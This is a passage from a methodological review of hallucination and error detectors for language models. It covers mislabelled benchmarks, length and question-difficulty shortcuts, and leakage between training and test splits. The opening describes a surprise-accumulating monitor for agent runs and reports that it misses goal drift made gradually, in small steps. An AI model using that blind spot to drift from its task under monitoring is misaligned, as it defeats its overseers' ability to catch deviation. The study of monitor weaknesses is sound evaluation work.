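Dubey's monitor is trained only on successful runs, so it avoids learning one benchmark's attacks. After each step it predicts the next one from the text, the token probabilities and details of the tool call, then measures how far the actual step differs from the prediction. It adds up this surprise, subtracting a fixed allowance at each step and never letting the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, ten steps with a surprise of 1.1 raise the total from zero to 6, while ten steps with a surprise of 0.4 leave it at zero.

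This design catches sudden changes better than slow ones. When Dubey abruptly changed an agent's goal, the monitor detected 66% to 86% of cases in four of five sets of runs. None of the monitors of this kind that he tested detected slow changes of goal. If an agent moves away from its task a little at a time, each step is close to what would be expected from the previous one, so the surprise may never exceed the allowance. Comparing the current step with the original request should work better for slow drift, but when Dubey tried measuring consistency across the whole run, the measure detected slow drift only weakly.

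The monitor also learned what was normal for one particular model. Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and types of failure. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs. Recalibrated on successful Llama runs, it reached 0.885. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, so most of the work in changing models is collecting enough successful runs with the new one.

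The fixed checks for required calls and correct totals needed no recalibration. On Llama, they caught all 110 failed runs and raised no false alarms on the 10 successful ones. Ten successful runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 25%. Still, rules based on what the task requires should depend less on a model's usual behaviour than a monitor that has learned that behaviour.

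## Are the correctness labels reliable?

AUROC measures how well a detector's ranking agrees with a set of labels, so labelling mistakes can make it too high or too low. The earlier example of seven answers had an AUROC of 0.83. If someone mislabels the highest-scoring correct answer (0.7) as an error, the AUROC rises to 1.00, even though the detector's scores haven't changed. If they mislabel the lowest-scoring correct answer (0.1) instead, it falls to 0.58.

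Programs produce most of these labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that six used human labels. Of the 61 with automatic labels, only 14 checked them against human judgements. LLM judges were the most common source (26 papers), followed by word-overlap measures (19).

### Labelling by word overlap

ROUGE-L is an overlap measure from summarization research. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is usually the F1 of the two, and a common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3. *Measuring the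 Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) still used this rule, alongside exact matching.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of the rule failing. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The shared sequence is one word long, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1. F1 is 2 × (1/12) × 1 ÷ (1/12 + 1) = 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. An answer of *n* words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(*n* + 1), so the rule rejects every such answer longer than five words.

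The rule can also accept wrong answers. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", one of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5. But the most frequent mistake in the study was penalizing long answers.

### The same detectors with different labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested six detectors on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Three of them (perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy) depend on token probabilities. The other three (EigenScore, eRank and LogDet) measure how widely the model's activations spread, in one answer or across several. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once with the ROUGE-L rule and once with GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer with the reference. The table gives the average AUROC over the three question sets.

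| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
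| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The paper's best-known figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity's advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) fell by about three quarters.

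The two sets of labels differed greatly in this case. ROUGE counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct and the judge counted 39.0%, so ROUGE must have rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. When the prompt included five examples with short answers, the two rates were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%, and perplexity's AUROC fell less, from 0.804 to 0.632.

The results for Llama give less support to the paper's title, because perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. The ranking of the six detectors still changed. eRank, which the researchers had adapted as a new detector, came first with ROUGE labels but fourth with the judge's. They present this as an example of how poor labels can mislead people who develop detectors.

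To test the labels, the researchers had three people label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and the annotators agreed well (kappa 0.80). The published precision and recall are consistent with 70 of the answers being hallucinations, of which ROUGE and the judge each caught 67. By these counts, ROUGE also wrongly flagged about 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge wrongly flagged about 24. Kappa with the human labels was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge.

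This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Exactly one of them is right in each such case, so ROUGE is wrong whenever the judge is right. The sample must also have included some agreements, since the published figures allow for at most 130 disagreements among the 200 answers. Even so, 0.14 is not a fair estimate of ROUGE's reliability on ordinary answers.

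The study also counted refusals as hallucinations. This has little effect on the perplexity result, since Mistral refused only 2% of those questions. But Llama refused 22% of the SQuAD questions when the prompt contained examples, and those refusals make up more than a quarter of its responses labelled as hallucinations there. *CHORD* (2026) instead groups abstentions with correct answers. A detector that gives refusals high scores would therefore do much better under the study's labels than under *CHORD*'s.

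### When the detector and the labels share a bias

Wrong labels can change the order of detectors as well as their scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when this happens. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. The measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled wrong with a random answer labelled correct, which leaves three possibilities:

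- Both labels are right, with probability *ab*. The detector then orders the pair properly as often as its true AUROC, *A*.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The pair is the wrong way round, so the detector appears to succeed with probability 1 − *A*.
- One label is wrong. The two answers are then both correct or both wrong, and the detector appears to succeed half the time.

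If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, adding these up gives a measured AUROC of 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − 0.5). With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still has the higher AUROC.

The formula fails when the detector and the labelling rule are both influenced by something else, such as length. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct and 50 are wrong, and that half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and a detector that scores long answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling rule's only mistake is to mark every long correct answer as wrong. It labels 25 answers correct, all of them short, and 75 answers wrong, of which 50 are long. When each answer labelled wrong is paired with each answer labelled correct,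 the length detector scores the one labelled wrong higher in two thirds of the pairs and ties in the rest, so its measured AUROC is 0.83. A useful detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, whose scores are unrelated to length, has a measured AUROC of only 0.70. The length detector therefore ranks above the useful one, and a larger sample wouldn't change that.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they compared eight detection methods under seven labelling rules, using four models and four question sets. Answer length was competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when an LLM judge assigned the labels. The researchers asked the models for a brief but complete sentence, which probably made the problem worse, because full sentences score badly on ROUGE-L F1 against references of one or two words.

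Using only the recall part of ROUGE-L removes the penalty for length. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* has a recall of 1 and would count as correct. On 450 answers with human labels, recall matched the labels better than F1 did, but less well than LLM judges did. However, a model can get full marks on recall by listing several possible answers if one of them is right.

### Answer length as a baseline

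In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length alone had a higher average AUROC than any of the six detectors when ROUGE supplied the labels. On Mistral it reached 0.908, compared with 0.817 for the best detector. With the judge's labels it dropped to 0.644, so most of its apparent success came from ROUGE scoring long answers lower. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no information but raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

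Length carries some real signal, since the answers that the judge marked wrong tended to be longer. Even with the judge's labels, length beat four of the six detectors on Mistral and three on Llama. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. On Llama the gap was larger, 0.721 against 0.773. The one-sentence answers in the experiments by Santilli and colleagues may have varied too little in length for this signal to show. Unless a study reports the AUROC of length alone, readers can't tell how much of a detector's score comes from length.

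### LLM judges as labellers

An LLM judge with a reference answer has a fairly simple task, because it only has to decide whether two texts agree. *HALP* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers from models that process images. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of citations, the average kappa between a Llama judge and people was 0.68, nearly the same as the 0.71 between two people.

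*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found 95.3% agreement between GPT-5 mini and human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. GPT-5 mini missed 4 of 873 wrong answers and rejected 83 of 980 correct ones, often because they were hedged or incomplete. The comparison excludes 147 answers that the model first labelled hallucinations but accepted on a second check, so agreement on a single reading may be lower.

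A judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 900 answers by three models to questions from three datasets. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The annotators counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail. One prompt told the judges to flag anything the reference did not support, and another gave them the annotators' rule. The table shows the judges' kappa with the human labels, with one column for each model that wrote the answers.

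| Labeller | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, "unsupported" prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, annotators' rule | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "unsupported" prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, annotators' rule | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, annotators' rule | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
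| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the "unsupported" prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. A short reference such as "1813" doesn't support the statement that Jane Austen wrote the book, so a judge that applies the prompt literally rejects an answer containing that statement. Claude Opus 4.7 evidently applied the same prompt less strictly. Mistral's answers were longer than the other models', which suggests that a badly worded prompt can bias an LLM judge against long answers, as ROUGE is. The best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3.

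These human labels also cast doubt on Mittal and Mittal's explanation of why their detectors failed. They labelled TruthfulQA answers by word overlap with the dataset's multiple-choice options, and all four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. They blamed the labels because about 60% of the answers were labelled as correct, while published accuracy for such small models is below 30%. But that accuracy comes from multiple-choice tests. Valjakka and colleagues' annotator found no error in 69% of written answers from three somewhat larger models, so a rate of 60% is not implausible in itself. The detectors may instead have failed because models can repeat common misconceptions with full confidence. Human labels for the same answers would be needed to show which explanation is right.

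Labels from fairly accurate automatic judges can still distort a comparison of detectors. Ilia and Aziz calculated the AUROC of seven uncertainty methods, first with human labels and then with labels from many automatic judges. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, the best method scored 0.92 with human labels but averaged 0.81 with labels from judges whose F1 was above 0.7. The weakest method fell less, from 0.69 to 0.62. The formula for unrelated mistakes predicts this kind of compression. But the order of the methods also changed in some tests, and judges with nearly the same F1 differed in how well they reproduced the human ranking. F1 doesn't measure whether a judge's mistakes fall on answers that a particular detector scores high or low.

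### Do labelling judges and detecting judges share mistakes?

Some detectors are themselves LLM judges, so they may also share biases with the judge that labels the answers. Suppose a detecting judge flags 30 of 40 wrong answers and 6 of 60 correct ones, which gives a true AUROC of 0.825. If the labelling judge makes exactly the same mistakes, the measured AUROC is 1.00. If it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, its labels are equally accurate, but the measured AUROC is 0.72.

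Several studies have found that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of most models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

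*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, from 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. However, people disagree about many of the questions, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

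The closest evidence for factual answers comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which used judges from four companies or laboratories on PopQA questions, without reference answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Chance alone would produce a figure of 50% if each judge independently rejected half of the correct answers. Even a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

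These findings probably overstate the problem for benchmarks where the labelling judge has a reference answer. A judge that would wrongly reject the claim that Belgrade was the capital of Yugoslavia can still match "Belgrade" to the reference. The risk is greater when references are missing or incomplete, and when the tested models help to write the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people relabelled existing benchmarks after reading the outputs of the two LLMs under test. If they could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and each LLM had one vote.

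A common precaution is to use different models for different roles. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a Qwen model to label the training data and a Llama model to label the test data. This prevents a detector from scoring higher by learning one judge's peculiarities, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both judges make. None of these studies measures how much shared mistakes raise the AUROC of a judge used as a detector. That would require scoring the same judge against both human labels and another judge's labels on the same answers.

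### Human labels on random samples

Human labels on a random sample of answers would settle most of these questions. At least two people would label each answer independently, using a stated rule for extra details and a separate category for refusals. The study would report their agreement as measured before they resolved any differences. Researchers could then calculate every detector's AUROC twice, once with the human labels and once with the automatic ones.

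Existing studies each do part of this. Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 randomly sampled answers, but all the answers came from one model. Valjakka and colleagues labelled answers from three models but did not test detectors on them. Ilia and Aziz tested detectors against human labels, but used only 100 answers for each combination of model and question set. If half of 100 answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.80 extends about 0.09 on either side, too wide to separate most of the detectors in this literature. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about 0.03.

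A cheaper approach is to measure a judge's error rates on a small human-labelled sample and correct for them statistically. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one model's correction to another can reverse a comparison of their accuracy. The labels collected by Valjakka and colleagues show how this could happen. With the "unsupported" prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 98% of Mistral's correct answers but 68% of Gemma's, so a correction based on Gemma would leave the estimate of Mistral's accuracy far too low. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels also carry over into the estimate of the judge's error rates.

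## Do detectors recognise errors or features of the dataset?

Even when its training labels are correct, a detector can learn to recognise features of the dataset instead of errors. If one author wrote the wrong answers and another wrote the right ones, or if most of the errors concern medieval history, a detector can score well by recognising the author or the topic. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucination comes from such patterns. In May 2026 they published a test of 22 methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and four of them on eleven other models.

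### A control that only compares texts

In four of the six datasets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions), the tested model reads answers that came with the dataset. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the prompt contains both a correct and a wrong answer, so the wording may reveal the label. They measure this with a control that turns answers into TF-IDF values and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The control does not use the model's activations or probabilities, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector's score as a possible product of the wording unless it beats the control by more than 0.05.

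The printed formula compares the wrong answer with the reference answer. This gives one number per question, which can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. The published scores presumably come from comparing each answer with the reference separately. A control that needs the reference is not a usable detector, because anyone who has the reference can mark the answer directly. A high score also doesn't prove that the dataset is flawed. Suppose the reference and the right answer are both "1813" and the wrong answer is "1797". The control separates the two answers perfectly, although nothing about "1797" itself shows that it is wrong.

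The control therefore matters only if the detector had access to both answers, which depends on how the experimenter writes the prompt. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing model safety, describes HaluEval prompts that contain either a factual answer or a hallucinated one.

The evidence of a problem is stronger for HaluEval. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT generated the wrong answers and a filtering step kept the more difficult ones. The right answers come from an older dataset, HotpotQA, so a detector can learn to tell ChatGPT's answers from HotpotQA's. The DeBERTa classifier described earlier lost only one point of F1 on these questions without the source. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test with answers that the model wrote itself, the AUROC of their probe, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of that drop may come from a different mix of errors, since the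 model's own mistakes replaced ChatGPT's. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain because their tables are inconsistent elsewhere, giving DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu as both 0.55 and 0.89.

The table shows the control and seven of the methods on three datasets, all with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.77 | not applicable |
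| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

These results only partly support the claim about the field's progress. If the wording of HaluEval had inflated the scores of existing methods, those methods should score well on it, but only one of the 14 in the comparison, HaMI, scored above 0.60. The methods that most clearly benefited were new ones that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed themselves, two of which reached 1.00. The low scores of the other existing methods may partly reflect how the researchers implemented them. Their rewritten version of MIND, for example, did poorly on most of their datasets, whereas MIND was among the best methods in *OpenHalDet*.

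### Were the other two datasets free of the problem?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu contrast these four datasets with HaluBench and RAGTruth, where they say models answered freely and the control scored about 0.50. Their results do not support that figure. They list no score for RAGTruth, and the control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on MedHallu and TruthfulQA.

HaluBench also doesn't fit their description. *Token-Guard* (2026) lists its six components as FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA, PubMedQA, HaluEval and RAGTruth. HaluEval is the dataset with the most obvious artefact, and HaluBench's makers created some of the other errors by altering the meaning of answers. This would explain why DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.725 when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, while the other 29 combinations of different training and test datasets gave values between 0.31 and 0.60.

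The components of HaluBench also differ in their share of errors. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) tested Lynx-8B, a model trained to check answers against a source, on each component. On five of them, its accuracy equalled its average recall over right and wrong answers, as happens when the two are equally common. On RAGTruth, its accuracy was 81% but its average recall was only 59%, so one kind of answer must be much more common there. A detector could therefore score slightly higher on HaluBench just by recognising which component an answer came from.

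The scores of about 0.91 for SAPLMA and DRIFT may still reflect some ability to recognise errors, since both beat the control by 0.14. The result also held across the twelve models, with each probe averaging 0.88. But HaluBench can't show how much of this would remain on unedited model answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in their table only 19 of the 21 methods with a score fall in that range. PRISM scored 0.39, and a probe that uses how much activations vary over ten samples scored 0.78. Chance would almost never produce 0.78, even if the test set was only the held-out fifth of the data, or 100 responses. They give 0.57 as the best result without explaining why it isn't 0.78.

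The setup may have made RAGTruth especially hard for these methods. The human labels are for responses from six older models, so Llama 3.3 must have processed those responses instead of generating its own. Its token probabilities measure how likely it would have been to generate the text, which may have little to do with how certain the original model was. The probes were also trained on at most 400 labelled responses.

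Methods that explicitly compare the response with the source have done better. Itkin's small network, for example, ranked whole RAGTruth responses with an AUROC of 0.795. But access to the source isn't enough by itself. Lynx-8B also has access to the source, and its average recall of 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Learning which questions are hard

A detector can also score well without judging any answers, if it learns which questions the model tends to get wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways in which this can happen:

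- The model may be strong in one subject and weak in another, so the topic predicts the label.
- A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one, so the form of the question predicts the label.
- The dataset may list only one of several correct answers. If the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong, and a detector can learn to expect errors on questions of this kind.

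To measure the total effect, they gave each question to a separate encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's input contained no answers and nothing from Llama. Its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, and was highest on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions.

Seo and colleagues then divided ParaRel so that no subject appeared in both training and test data. The question-only classifier's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. They subtract the first score from the second to estimate what the probe learned about the model itself, which gives 0.06 before the change and 0.13 after it. The subtraction assumes that information about the question and information about the model add separately to AUROC, which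 may not be true. The probe's drop from 0.89 to 0.70 also doesn't measure the shortcut alone. The new division made the test harder in general, because a probe may recognise Llama's real ignorance about subjects the probe was trained on but miss it for others.

Their probe, like the question-only probe that Bhatnagar and colleagues tested, reads the activations before the model answers, so it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

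### Comparing answers to the same question

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how to separate the two abilities when a dataset contains several answers to each question. Some of the pairs of wrong and right answers that AUROC compares come from the same question, and others come from two different questions. If λ is the share of pairs from the same question, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

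A detector that uses only the question gives all answers to that question the same score. Every within-question pair is then a tie, so the detector's within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Suppose a model answers a hard question ten times and gets it wrong nine times, then answers an easy question ten times and gets it wrong once. A question-only detector gives every answer to the hard question a high score and every answer to the easy one a low score. The ten wrong and ten right answers form 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

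| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Easy question | 81 | correct |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | tie |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | tie |
| Easy question | Hard question | 1 | reversed |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The AUROC is 0.50 on the 18 within-question pairs and 81/82, or 0.99, on the 82 between-question pairs. Putting these values into the formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.99, which is also 0.90. The pooled score is high even though the detector cannot identify which of the ten answers to the hard question is right.

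Larger datasets make this harder to notice. With fifty questions of each kind, only 0.36% of the pairs come from the same question, so getting all of them right would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. With one answer per question, as in many benchmarks, there are no such pairs. A high pooled AUROC then doesn't show whether a detector judges answers or only recognises questions, because both kinds of detector can order most pairs from different questions correctly.

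### How large the gap is in practice

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) reports both figures for three detectors that read activations. HARP scores each token from the last layer and keeps the highest score. ACT-ViT processes a grid of layers and tokens much as an image model processes pixels. The paper's own detector, LOTUS, summarises nine middle layers in 896 numbers and classifies them with a random forest. Each model gave ten answers per question, and no question appeared in both training and test data.

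| Detector | Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B, pooled | Qwen2.5 7B, within | Llama 3.1 8B, pooled | Llama 3.1 8B, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | TruthfulQA | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.796 | 0.678 |
| ACT-ViT | TruthfulQA | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.891 | 0.835 |
| LOTUS | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| HARP | TyDiQA | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| ACT-ViT | TyDiQA | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.805 |
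| LOTUS | TyDiQA | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, the within-question figure is 0.06 to 0.12 lower, and HARP loses more than a third of its advantage over chance. On TyDiQA there is no consistent gap, possibly because every question comes with a passage containing the answer, so errors may depend less on what the model knows about a topic. All three detectors stay well above 0.5 in every test, so they must be responding to some property of the individual answers. This may include length, since the labels depend partly on word overlap with the reference.

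The test data also contain every question on which all ten answers were wrong. These questions count towards the pooled AUROC, where a detector can score higher by recognising the question, but they provide no within-question pairs of right and wrong answers.

The gap was much larger in Bulut's study of probes that predict whether a reasoning model will solve a mathematics problem. Using a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, he reconstructed a published probe that reads the activations after four tokens of reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem did little better, peaking at 0.556 after 32 tokens.

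In a separate test, Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. He scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution or the text of the problem, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes of reasoning outcomes. Like the text-similarity control, the score is not a practical detector, because it requires knowing whether the other attempts were correct.

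These findings don't carry over directly to detectors that read the complete answer, such as HARP, ACT-ViT and LOTUS. After four tokens the model has hardly begun its reasoning, so there may be nothing yet that separates a future success from a future failure.

### Sharing questions between training and test data

The problem gets worse if researchers split the data at random by answer instead of by question. With ten answers per question and three quarters of the answers used for training, a question appears in both the training and test sets with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%.

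Sharma and colleagues found that HARP's released code divides the data this way. When they did the same, HARP's pooled AUROC on Natural Questions with Qwen rose from 0.677 to 0.810, the largest increase in their comparison. LOTUS's rose from 0.793 to 0.911. The increases were smallest on TriviaQA with Qwen, at 0.02 for LOTUS and 0.04 for HARP. Both ways of dividing the data produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so readers can't tell from the sizes which one a study used.

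### Differences between subjects can also hide a signal

Differences between questions can hurt a detector as well as help it. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested scores that need no training, such as the "hidden score", which measures how widely a response's activations spread. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ready-made sentences such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", some with the wrong number. For the largest errors, the hidden score's AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words. When the researchers pooled the three subjects, it was only 0.57.

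The score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a correct answer in one subject could look more suspicious than a wrong answer in another. To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues changed each answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 and scored all six versions. They then subtracted the average of these six scores from the original score and divided the result by the six scores' standard deviation. On the smallest errors, which had been the hardest to detect, the pooled AUROC of the hidden score rose from 0.56 to 0.96.

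This comparison within one question suggests that the activations did contain information about the error. But it needs a program that can find the answer in the text and produce plausible alternatives, which is easy when the answer is a number and much harder when it is an explanation.

### Familiar associations

Some detectors may respond to familiarity instead of truth. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies in which a surname determined details such as birthplace with a chosen probability. At a probability of zero, some detectors could identify when the model was inventing facts about a person absent from its training data. As the probability rose to 0.9, detectors based on perplexity, entropy, attention scores and linear probes all got much worse, because the surname made the model confident about these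 people too.

At a probability of 0.9, however, a guess based on the surname is usually right. If the experiment counted every answer about an unknown person as a hallucination, many of the answers it counted were correct. The researchers' second test, on the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, avoids this problem by checking the models' answers to SimpleQA questions against reference answers. They sorted the questions by how often the people and things in the question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. The more often they appeared together, the worse the detectors performed, and in the top fifth of questions most detectors were barely better than chance. A wrong answer that names a well-known colleague of the right person, for example, may therefore escape detectors that would catch a random name.

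### When question difficulty is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a detector has judged the answer or only the difficulty of the question. Suppose a company's chatbot answers each question once, and its questions are like the hard and easy ones in the example above. Flagging every answer to a hard question would help reviewers, because it would catch 90% of the errors and only 10% of the correct answers. Bulut also accepts that predictions of difficulty are useful for deciding which model should answer a question.

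The same detector would be useless for choosing the best of ten answers to one question, or for checking whether a rewritten answer is better than the first. It would also become less accurate after an update that taught the model to answer the hard questions, because it would keep flagging answers to those questions even though most were now correct.

### From synthetic errors to real ones

Researchers often train detectors on artificial errors because real ones are rare and take a lot of work to find. These detectors may learn to recognise the editing instead of the error. One safeguard is to construct the errors carefully, as Ivanov and colleagues did in *ToolHACE*. Another is to train on edited text and then test on errors people made naturally.

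Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, did this with reviews of scientific papers. They took human-written reviews from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and had a language model insert false statements about the reviewed paper, such as a wrong number or a comparison the paper never made. They then discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged. The dataset covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews.

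Four ready-made fact-checking systems barely distinguished edited reviews from originals. Their Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was at most 0.03. A Qwen3 32B model fine-tuned on the dataset reached 0.81. When other language models inserted the errors in the test data, its average F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02, so it hadn't merely learned to recognise one model's edits. However, all the editing models had similar instructions and could have left similar traces.

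A test on real errors rules out the explanation that the detector relies on traces of editing. Lin and colleagues manually checked 1,161 unedited NeurIPS reviews and found 20 false statements. A detector trained only on artificial errors in ICLR reviews found all 20. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to about 83%, but random flagging at the same rate would have found only four or five.

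The detector's false-positive rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if the researchers counted by review. On artificial errors, the published precision and recall of a similar detector imply a rate of about 4%. The ability to recognise errors therefore transferred better than the ability to leave sound reviews alone. Lin and colleagues inspected flagged reviews and found that quotation caused some of the false alarms. A reviewer may repeat an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticise it, and the detector then flags the exaggeration as the reviewer's own.

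## Does a high AUROC mean useful alarms?

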